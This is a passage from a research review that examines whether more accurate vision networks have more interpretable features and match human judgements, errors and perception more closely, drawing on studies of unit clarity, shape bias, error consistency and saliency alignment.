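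More accurate models also differ from less accurate ones in architecture and training data, so the correlation alone does not show that better performance makes units less clear. Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked one ResNet-50 while training it on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the images. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined slowly while accuracy kept rising. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models because the architecture, data and objective stayed the same, but it comes from only one network.

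The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as the colour blue, which makes it slightly more likely that an image shows a fish, and later replaces them with more complex features that are harder to understand. The decline resembles the first drop in Olah's curve, but the recovery he expected in stronger networks did not follow.

The averages also don't show where the models differ. The clearest units scored about 0.95 in most models, but some models had a large group of units barely above 0.5. A stronger network with a lower average may therefore have as many clear units as a weaker one, as the study of shared units in larger models also suggested.

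### Units or directions

Many of the unclear units may be polysemantic, in which case the network's features could still be clear as directions across several units. Zimmermann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the directions were little clearer than the units. In a ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.854 for single units to as much as 0.922 for directions. Directions therefore help most where single units are unclear, so comparing networks by single units can underrate how clear the features are in networks with more superposition.

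The same advantage appears in older networks and with other methods. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, explanations based on single neurons were less interpretable than those based on the activations' principal components.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 481 people on units and directions from ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older and less accurate convolutional network. They chose 80 units from each. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the activations of the whole layer with ten directions. This method approximates the activations A, with one row per image or part of an image, by

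A ≈ ZDᵀ

where D holds the directions, Z records how strongly each is present, and neither contains negative numbers. The researchers then tested the direction that was most often the strongest in those 300 images.

Participants recognised what the images had in common more reliably for directions than for units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but this difference did not appear when they judged units.

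The researchers explained the change by measuring how many units each direction combines. They used a formula that they later also applied to images. For a list x of n values,

H = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √Σx_i²) / (√n − 1)

H is 1 if only one value is nonzero and 0 if all values are equal. With four units, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has an H of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. ResNet-50's directions had lower H than VGG16's, which indicates more superposition, so examining units one at a time missed more of ResNet-50's clear features.

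In this pair, the more accurate network had the more understandable features, as the convergence view predicts. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result weakens the case against convergence from the 835 models. The negative correlation between accuracy and interpretability in those models might partly reflect greater superposition in the more accurate ones rather than less understandable features.

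### Right answers without understanding

The two-choice task also has a flaw that is independent of superposition. If the nine weak examples include a lot of corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can choose the other image without any idea of what the unit detects.

To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking of 50,000 images, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%).

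In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above the new baselines for guesswork and ViT-B/32 is about 26 or 27 points above, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. Participants who can answer 60% of the ResNet-50 trials correctly at baseline have only 40 points left to gain, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. As a share of the possible gain, the results are nearly equal, at 23/40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32. The control therefore shows that the original three-point lead is not meaningful, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 has clearer units.

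The automated score has the same weakness, because its formula also uses the weak examples. Suppose the strong examples in the worked case above are uninformative, so that both new images have a similarity of 0.40 to them. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and Δ(q⁻) is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. The difference of 0.15 still gives a p of 0.72, well above 0.5. The MIS can therefore predict human scores very accurately and still include whatever people gain by elimination. That gain could strengthen or weaken the correlation if it varies with accuracy across the 835 models, but nobody has measured it for more than two of them.

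### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues asked people to point to a feature or describe it, to prevent them from succeeding by elimination. They compared six vision transformers: supervised ViT-S and ViT-B models, and ViT-B versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They tested directions from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation, rather than single units.

They selected features that mattered for classification.

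1. They trained a linear probe for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on each model.
2. They chose 559 photographs, one for each of the broader categories into which the classes fall.
3. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction, leaving out any feature that was active in more than 10% of all patches.

This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features were important for several photographs, so the trials covered 1,305 different features in the supervised ViT-B but only 545 in CLIP.

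For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the model's response changes. In the pointing task, participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph.

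The researchers scored each click against the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to wheels, and its value is below average at 70% of the pixels in a car photograph, so m = 0.70. A click on a tyre, at a pixel whose value exceeds 91% of the others, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on the door, at a pixel whose value exceeds only 35% of the others, scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in a small spot or across the whole image. Colin and colleagues call the result localizability.

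In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The descriptions gave two measures of what the researchers call semanticity. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the feature's strongest location in each of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and crops score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

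After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median scores for each model and its average confidence rating. The ImageNet accuracies come from a conference abstract on the pointing experiment, by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
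|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised ViT-B in pointing, plausibility and agreement. The gap was large for DINOv2 and SigLIP in pointing but smaller elsewhere. In plausibility, for example, CLIP scored 0.076 above the level of unrelated descriptions, compared with 0.083 for the supervised ViT-B. In pointing, the much smaller supervised ViT-S scored less than a point higher than CLIP and DINOv3.

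People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. A researcher who feels sure what DINOv2's example images have in common may therefore be wrong, and other people may see something different.

CLIP ViT-B/16 was one of the six models and also scored the descriptions for plausibility, which might have given it an advantage. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. Among the size-B models, the supervised one always ranked first and SigLIP last.

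### What six models can and cannot show

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but they tested too few models to establish this. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for pointing, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement. None was significant, but with only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.81 to reach significance. The 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation or a moderate positive one.

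The paper also describes these values as rank correlations, but the figures in the table give an ordinary correlation of −0.48 for pointing and a rank correlation of −0.75. The rank correlation is still not significant, but it makes the claim that accuracy and interpretability are independent look weaker. Segmentation accuracy had similarly negative correlations, from −0.54 to −0.77. The correlations were close to zero for a test of whether a model can tell which patches belong to the same object.

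Pairs of models with similar accuracy are more informative. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but people located DINOv3's features much better (79.6 versus 71.0). CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions and are within two points of each other in accuracy, yet their pointing scores differ by more than eight. Accuracy cannot explain these gaps. They fit the view that training matters more than capability, although DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ in their data as well as their objectives. The gap between CLIP and SigLIP also shows that learning from captions does not guarantee understandable features.

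The selection of features may have favoured the supervised models. These models were trained to separate ImageNet's classes, and the researchers used ImageNet photographs to test the features that mattered most for those classes. The foundation models were trained on other data and for more general use. Some of their clearest features might help with tasks such as judging depth or reading text, but those features would have been unlikely to be selected. A fairer comparison would also choose features by their importance for tasks that none of the models had trained on.

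The results also apply only to the final representation. In the automated study of 835 models, clarity rose through most of a network's depth and then dropped in the last tenth. In the nine-network experiment, later layers were clearer than early ones in the two CLIP models, but this trend was much weaker in their ImageNet-trained counterparts. A comparison of middle layers could therefore rank the models differently.

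The supervised models' lead depends on how the researchers drew the heatmaps. They rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another way to estimate where a feature is active.

| Model | Pointing score with RISE | Pointing score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

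With HSIC, the supervised ViT-B leads DINOv3 by only 1.4 points instead of 6.4, and the supervised ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues consider the broad order preserved, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, 0.71, is not significant with six models. DINOv2 and SigLIP are well behind in both sets of scores. The evidence that features are harder to locate is therefore much stronger for these two models than for foundation models in general.

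Uncertainty about the features themselves seems to matter less. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on each model, 80% of the supervised ViT-B's features reappeared, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Counting only the features that reappeared changed each model's pointing score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

The pointing task may have a flaw similar to that of the two-choice task. Participants who do not understand a feature can still click on the main object, and they will often be right because the researchers chose features that help to classify it. This strategy might work better for some models than for others. Repeating the pointing task with uninformative examples would show how much the strategy helps.

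### Do features that occupy a small area make more sense?

Colin and colleagues found two properties that predicted the scores better than accuracy did. One was locality, or how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it by applying the formula for H to the pixels of each heatmap. Across the six models, average locality correlated with pointing at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. People can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active only on a dog's nose than when it is active over half the image and they have to guess what matters there.

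The scoring rule does not automatically give higher scores to features confined to small areas, and if anything it gives them lower ones. Random clicks would average 0.40 in the car example, where 70% of the pixels are below average, and 0.50 if only half were.

The other property was agreement with people's broad similarity judgements. On judgements from the THINGS database, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with the three measures. On a second dataset, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71, and none was significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict any of the scores. These results fit the finding that people could more easily name the dimensions that many networks share, since those dimensions also follow broad categories. But six models are too few to separate the two properties, because the models with more local features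 may also be the ones that group objects as people do.

The result for locality also seems to conflict with the nine-network experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected people to understand a unit better if its activity peaked in one place. But in the convolutional networks they examined, the local contrast in a unit's activation map had no clear relation to how well people understood the unit (rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.14). How rarely a unit was active did not predict how well people understood it either.

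One possible explanation is that the experiments tested different things. A polysemantic unit can respond to a small area in every image and still be hard to understand, because that area may show a wheel in one image and a cat's face in another. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so locality may help people only once each feature represents one thing. The tasks also differed. In the two-choice task, participants saw no heatmaps and didn't have to locate the feature. In the newer experiment, they saw heatmaps in both tasks, and a compact bright spot may make a feature easier to describe as well as easier to find.

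Another difference is that Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within each network, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models. Some other difference in training could make DINOv3's average feature more local and clearer than DINOv2's, even if the more local features within each model were no clearer than the rest. Colin and colleagues could test this by comparing locality and pointing scores across the hundreds of features they collected for each model. A clear relation within every model would make locality a more convincing cause, while the lack of one would suggest that some other difference between the models is responsible.

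## Whether stronger models judge and err as people do

Researchers also compare networks' behaviour with people's, because a network may give the same answers as people even if its features are hard to interpret. Whether more capable models behave more like people depends on the test. The largest models rely on shape far more than older ones did, and some models trained on very large datasets make errors slightly more like people's. But more accurate networks are hardly better at matching people's similarity judgements, and beyond a certain accuracy they agree less with people about which parts of an image matter.

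### Shape against texture

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined photographs of objects with pictures of textures to make 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or bottle. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

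The resulting score, which later studies such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also use, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

Among answers that matched either an image's shape or its texture, people chose shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Among AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, shape bias fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, but three networks with different architectures are too few to establish a trend.

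ImageNet may encourage this reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process only small windows of an image. With windows 9 pixels wide, too small to contain the outline of most objects, a BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers also made Stylized-ImageNet, which gives each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture no longer indicates the class. The same kind of BagNet, trained and tested on these images, reached only 10.0%.

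A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for one trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7%, so training on stylised images does not have to reduce accuracy.

Later models came closer to people without such specially made images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest recorded at the time. Google trained this model on about 4 billion images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet.

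| Observer | Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion images, then ImageNet | 87% |

ViT-22B is the best evidence that scale makes models more human-like in this respect, but its training data grew along with its size. The Stylized-ImageNet result shows that changing the data alone can produce almost as large a change. ViT-22B's 87% score is also from 2023, so it doesn't show how DINOv3 or other recent models would score.

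Shape bias does not rise steadily in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, either. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between shape bias and the size of the language model, and OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores. A smaller model, InstructBLIP with the Flan-T5-xl language model, followed shape 68.2% of the time when it answered a question about the object and 67.1% when it described the picture.

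### Problems with the shape-bias score

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the shape-bias ratio because it hides how often a model recognises either cue. Suppose one network gives 640 shape answers and 160 texture answers on the 1,280 images, while another gives 64 and 16. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the second network recognises neither shape nor texture in 1,200 images. The paper proposes a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, meant to show how well a model uses each cue.

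It also questions whether the images separate shape from texture at all. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues used textures such as many bottles side by side, each with its own shape. A network that answers "bottle" counts as following texture, even if it has recognised a small bottle by its outline. The researchers also noted that many of the combined images seemed hard for both people and networks.

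Networks with a high shape bias can also recognise objects poorly. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that each increase in the strength of adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Yet rotating the images by 90 degrees cut such networks' accuracy by 50%. They may rely on outlines more than ordinary networks do but still recognise shapes less flexibly than people.

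### Do models fail on the same images?

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance, e, depends on their accuracies p and q:

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

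Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. Then e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each makes 20 errors, and κ depends on how many of these fall on the same images.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | o | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

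*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks made very similar errors, whatever their architecture, but that these errors matched people's little more often than expected by chance. This was also true of CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that some researchers then considered the best model of the primate visual system. Its errors resembled those of a standard ResNet-50.

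To find out whether newer models did better, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, noisy or rotated photographs. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds, which limited the role of feedback in the brain and made the comparison with networks fairer. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
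|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400M | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14M | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940M | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28M | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300M | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.28M | 43.4% | 0.165 |

BiT-M and SWSL are convolutional networks trained on larger collections than ImageNet, and Noisy Student learned partly from labels produced by another network. CLIP scored highest, with a κ of 0.281, but the improvement over ResNet-50's 0.208 is small. If two observers each misclassify 20 of 100 images, they share between 8 and 9 errors at CLIP's κ, about 7 at ResNet-50's, and 4 by chance. People still agreed with each other considerably more than with any model.

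Noisy Student was by far the most accurate of the 52 models on the altered images, but its errors were barely more similar to people's than AlexNet's were.

### Size, data and training

Some networks in the study differ only in size, and extra capacity alone did not make their errors more human-like. The researchers tested SimCLR, a self-supervised method, on ResNet-50s of one, two and four times the standard width. Accuracy on altered images rose from 59.6% to 64.4% and then 67.7%, while error consistency with humans barely changed (0.179, 0.180 and 0.179). The BiT-M networks came in three depths, each with a narrower and a wider version, and the wider version had lower consistency at every depth.

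Across all 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more images than ImageNet contains was associated with higher error consistency. Noisy Student is a clear exception, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers also looked for the cause of CLIP's lead. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that CLIP had relabelled, but its agreement with people did not improve much. A CLIP model that used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did surprisingly badly on most altered images. Learning from captions therefore seems to make a network more human-like only when combined with a suitable architecture.

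Across five ResNet-50s, from the one with no adversarial training to the one with the strongest, error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240, while accuracy on altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that human-like behaviour comes from capability, and it fits the view that the training signal matters more.

The results also differ by type of image. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and the shape-texture images, people outperformed the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, which included noisy, low-contrast and rotated images, models had overtaken people in accuracy, and further gains did not make their errors more human-like.

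Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar images make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts. On edge drawings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same photographs, and only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. But on silhouettes, its consistency was 0.71 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with the other ResNet-50, so training data are not the main influence on errors for every kind of image.

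### What kappa mixes together

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that error consistency depends too much on accuracy. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, the highest possible value is

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

Suppose a person recognises 75% of a set of edge drawings and a network recognises 25%. Then κ cannot exceed 0.2, even if the person recognises every drawing that the network does. This limit rises as the network's accuracy approaches the person's, so some of the progress on sketches and silhouettes may come from the smaller gap in accuracy rather than from closer agreement on which images are hard.

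The high agreement among networks may also come partly from how the earlier studies converted 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories. They averaged the probabilities of the classes in each category, and Qian and colleagues found that on edge drawings this made networks heavily favour some categories. Two networks that both overuse the answer "knife", for example, will fail together on many images of other objects. When the researchers instead fitted a new classifier for the 16 categories, the unusually high agreement largely disappeared.

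Their alternative, decision variable correlation, compares how strongly each image favours one category over another.

1. Take two categories, such as cars and boats, and each observer's activations for the same images.
2. Reduce the activations to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates cars from boats.
3. Record each image's position along this direction. A position near the middle means that the image is hard to classify.
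4. Within each category, correlate one observer's positions with the other's, then average the results over all pairs of categories.

Unlike κ, this score does not change if an observer leans towards one answer. For example, adding 3 to every position could turn all of a network's answers into "car" without changing the order of the images or the distances between them.

Qian and colleagues compared networks with recordings from two macaques rather than with people's answers, because the method requires activations. The recordings came from 100 neurons per animal in the IT cortex and V4, an earlier visual area, while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. To correct for noise, the researchers divided the correlation between two observers by the agreement between halves of each observer's units.

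The monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29 with the monkeys, and the more accurate networks matched the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). Networks trained on more data averaged 0.24, and adversarially trained ones 0.27. On error consistency, by contrast, adversarial training and, on average, larger datasets brought networks closer to people.

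Differences between the experiments, as well as the statistics, may explain the disagreement. The macaque study used recognisable objects on natural backgrounds, while the human study used altered images, where robustness matters more. The macaque study also tested only two animals, which viewed the images passively instead of having to name them. Qian and colleagues caution against applying the result directly to people. Their result still shows that higher accuracy can accompany a weaker match in which images are easy or hard, even with a measure that removes the effect of accuracy differences.

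### The odd one out

Similarity judgements test how a model organises objects instead of whether it names them correctly. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million judgements in which 5,301 people picked the odd one out of three photographs from the THINGS dataset.

A model's answer comes from the cosine similarities between its representations of the three photographs. If the similarity is 0.8 for a cat and a dog, 0.2 for the cat and a candelabra, and 0.3 for the dog and the candelabra, the candelabra is the odd one out. Random guessing would match a third of people's choices, and even a perfect model could match only about 67.2%, because people disagree about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

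Agreement with people was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.099) or the number of parameters. In comparisons that varied one factor at a time, the training objective mattered more than the architecture. Different architectures trained with the same objective matched people about equally well, although their ImageNet accuracies varied considerably. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives matched people to very different degrees.

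Self-supervised networks showed the same pattern. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to separate the representations of different photographs, matched people better than three methods that only bring together different views of the same photograph, even though those three had higher ImageNet accuracy.

A network might contain the right information but give it the wrong weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted a linear transformation to each model's activations that brought the model's choices as close as possible to people's, then tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Agreement improved substantially, but its correlation with ImageNet accuracy rose to only 0.222, and larger models still had no advantage.

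The transformation did make the benefit of varied data clearer. Image-text models and a large transformer trained on 3 billion labelled images now matched people best, scoring between 60% and 61.5%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the maximum. The image-text models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubt that more data of this kind will close the gap.

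Agreement also depended on the type of object, so an average score can hide large differences. Networks represented food and animals much as people do, but most were worse at grouping objects related to sport or royalty. Without the transformation, image-text models did well on animals but were among the worst at matching people's choices about vehicles.

Two smaller datasets, in which people arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, gave the same overall result. A model's training objective and training data predicted its agreement with people, but its accuracy and size did not. It was also agreement on these broad judgements that went with more understandable features in the six vision transformers that Colin and colleagues tested.

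### Which parts of the image matter

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* compares the image regions that are important to people and to networks. The human data came from two online games. In both, a player selected the parts of a photograph that seemed most useful for recognising the object, and these parts gradually appeared on a blank canvas until a partner could name the object. The partner was another person in Clicktionary, which covered 200 images, and the network VGG-16 in ClickMe, which covered 196,499.

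For each photograph, the researchers combined many players' choices into a map of the probability that a player selected each pixel. For each network, they made a saliency map, which shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. They correlated the two maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps made from two halves of the players. A network with a correlation of 0.25, for example, has an alignment of 0.25/0.66, or 38%.

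DenseNet-121 had the highest alignment with people of the 84 networks. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. People chose faces on animals and functional parts on tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

Some of the agreement between people and networks, even the 38%, could come from a shared preference for the centre of the picture. People often choose the centre, and the average of all the human maps, used as a prediction for every photograph, did at least as well as half of the networks.

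The exact size of the decline is also open to doubt. Players in ClickMe had to help VGG-16 recognise the object, so their choices may have suited that network. The trend also appeared in Clicktionary, where both partners were people, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Saliency is a more serious concern because it measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and ordinary networks respond strongly to tiny patterns that people cannot see. A network might use a dog's face for its decision and still have a scattered saliency map.

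The researchers therefore added a test that did not depend on saliency. They showed 199 people photographs in which only part of the important area was visible, and gave them 0.55 seconds to say whether each contained an animal. They gave networks the same images and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy improved as more of the area was visible. Again, more accurate networks were less like people, and the closest match was the BagNet with 63% accuracy.

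### Training networks to use the same regions

The decline is not an unavoidable cost of accuracy. The same researchers developed the neural harmonizer, which adds the human maps to ordinary training through the loss

L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(m_i)⁺ − z(h_i)⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here m_i is the network's map at resolution i, and h_i is the human map at the same resolution. The function z gives each map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. L_class is the usual classification loss, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the human maps and this penalty count, respectively.

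Comparing the maps at several resolutions rewards a network for finding the right general area even if it misses the exact pixels. The researchers trained four networks this way, using ClickMe maps for the training photographs that had them. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNet-B0's accuracy hardly changed.

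Higher alignment is partly expected, because the loss rewards it directly. The test with partly visible animals is more informative, because the networks were not trained on people's decisions in that task. The harmonised transformer came much closer to people there too, so the change in how it used visual information affected its answers as well as its saliency maps.

The comparison dates from 2022, and most of its 84 networks learned only from ImageNet. The researchers think the decline is at least as likely to come from better use of ImageNet's shortcuts as from superhuman vision. If shortcuts are the cause, models trained on broader data might not show the decline. The researchers did not try their method on CLIP because of the cost of training such a model.

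### Images that only the network recognises

All of these tests start from pictures that people can at least partly recognise. Model metamers reverse the procedure. A metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural photograph, though the two may look completely different to a person.

Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds the brightness of two pixels. The images (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all produce an activation of 4, so every later layer responds to them identically. A person would see a bright spot on the left in the first, a bright spot on the right in the second and an even grey in the third. Real networks have many more units, but they also discard information at many stages. To find a metamer of a photograph, researchers can start from random noise and adjust its pixels until a chosen layer responds to it as it does to the photograph.

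Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that people mostly could not recognise synthetic images that a network treats as identical to natural ones. Other networks mostly failed to recognise them too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that matter to the others. Similar answers are therefore limited evidence of shared features, because two networks may agree with each other and with people on every natural photograph yet respond differently to a synthetic image that one of them treats as identical to a photograph of a cat.

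According to Qian and colleagues, people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, although a network's robustness does not by itself predict how recognisable its metamers are. This improvement fits the finding that adversarial training removes some of the patterns people can't see. The improvement did not extend to the monkeys' decision variables, which these networks did not match any more closely.

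### Why the tests disagree

Each test misses differences that another can detect. If a person recognises a cat by the outline of its ears and a network by the fur on them, their maps of important regions can match perfectly, and their answers will match on photographs of ordinary cats. Only an image that combines a cat's outline with another animal's skin would show that they use different features.

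The odd-one-out task only compares objects from different categories, so good agreement on it doesn't show agreement within a category, such as whether the same photographs of cats are hard for both a model and a person to recognise.

Even among versions of one model, which is the most human-like can depend on the measure. The Google researchers fine-tuned ViT-22B at three image resolutions. The version for images 224 pixels wide was the most accurate on altered images, the 384-pixel version came closest to people's accuracies, and the 560-pixel version made the most human-like errors. All three set records at the time.

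The choice of test images can reverse a result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 study by Ullman and colleagues, who gradually cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a tiny further reduction could make far fewer people recognise it. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the recognition gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision models, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features the models lack.

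But they had chosen the crops at the point where people's recognition failed. When other researchers chose crops where a network's recognition failed, the network had the larger gap and people had a small one. The shape-texture images may be biased in a similar but milder way, because Geirhos and colleagues made them only from pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly.

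## Whether stronger models resemble the visual brain more closely

More accurate networks used to be better at predicting brain activity, but the evidence conflicts for the strongest networks. Their predictions of electrode recordings from monkeys have levelled off or got worse. Predictions of human brain scans still seem to improve, though only slightly when researchers change just a network's size. The studies used different species, recordings, models and measures, each of which could affect the result.

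### Turning brain recordings into a score

In monkeys, researchers usually record with electrodes in the visual cortex, each of which picks up one neuron or a few. In people, they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. It locates brain activity less precisely than fMRI but times it much more precisely.

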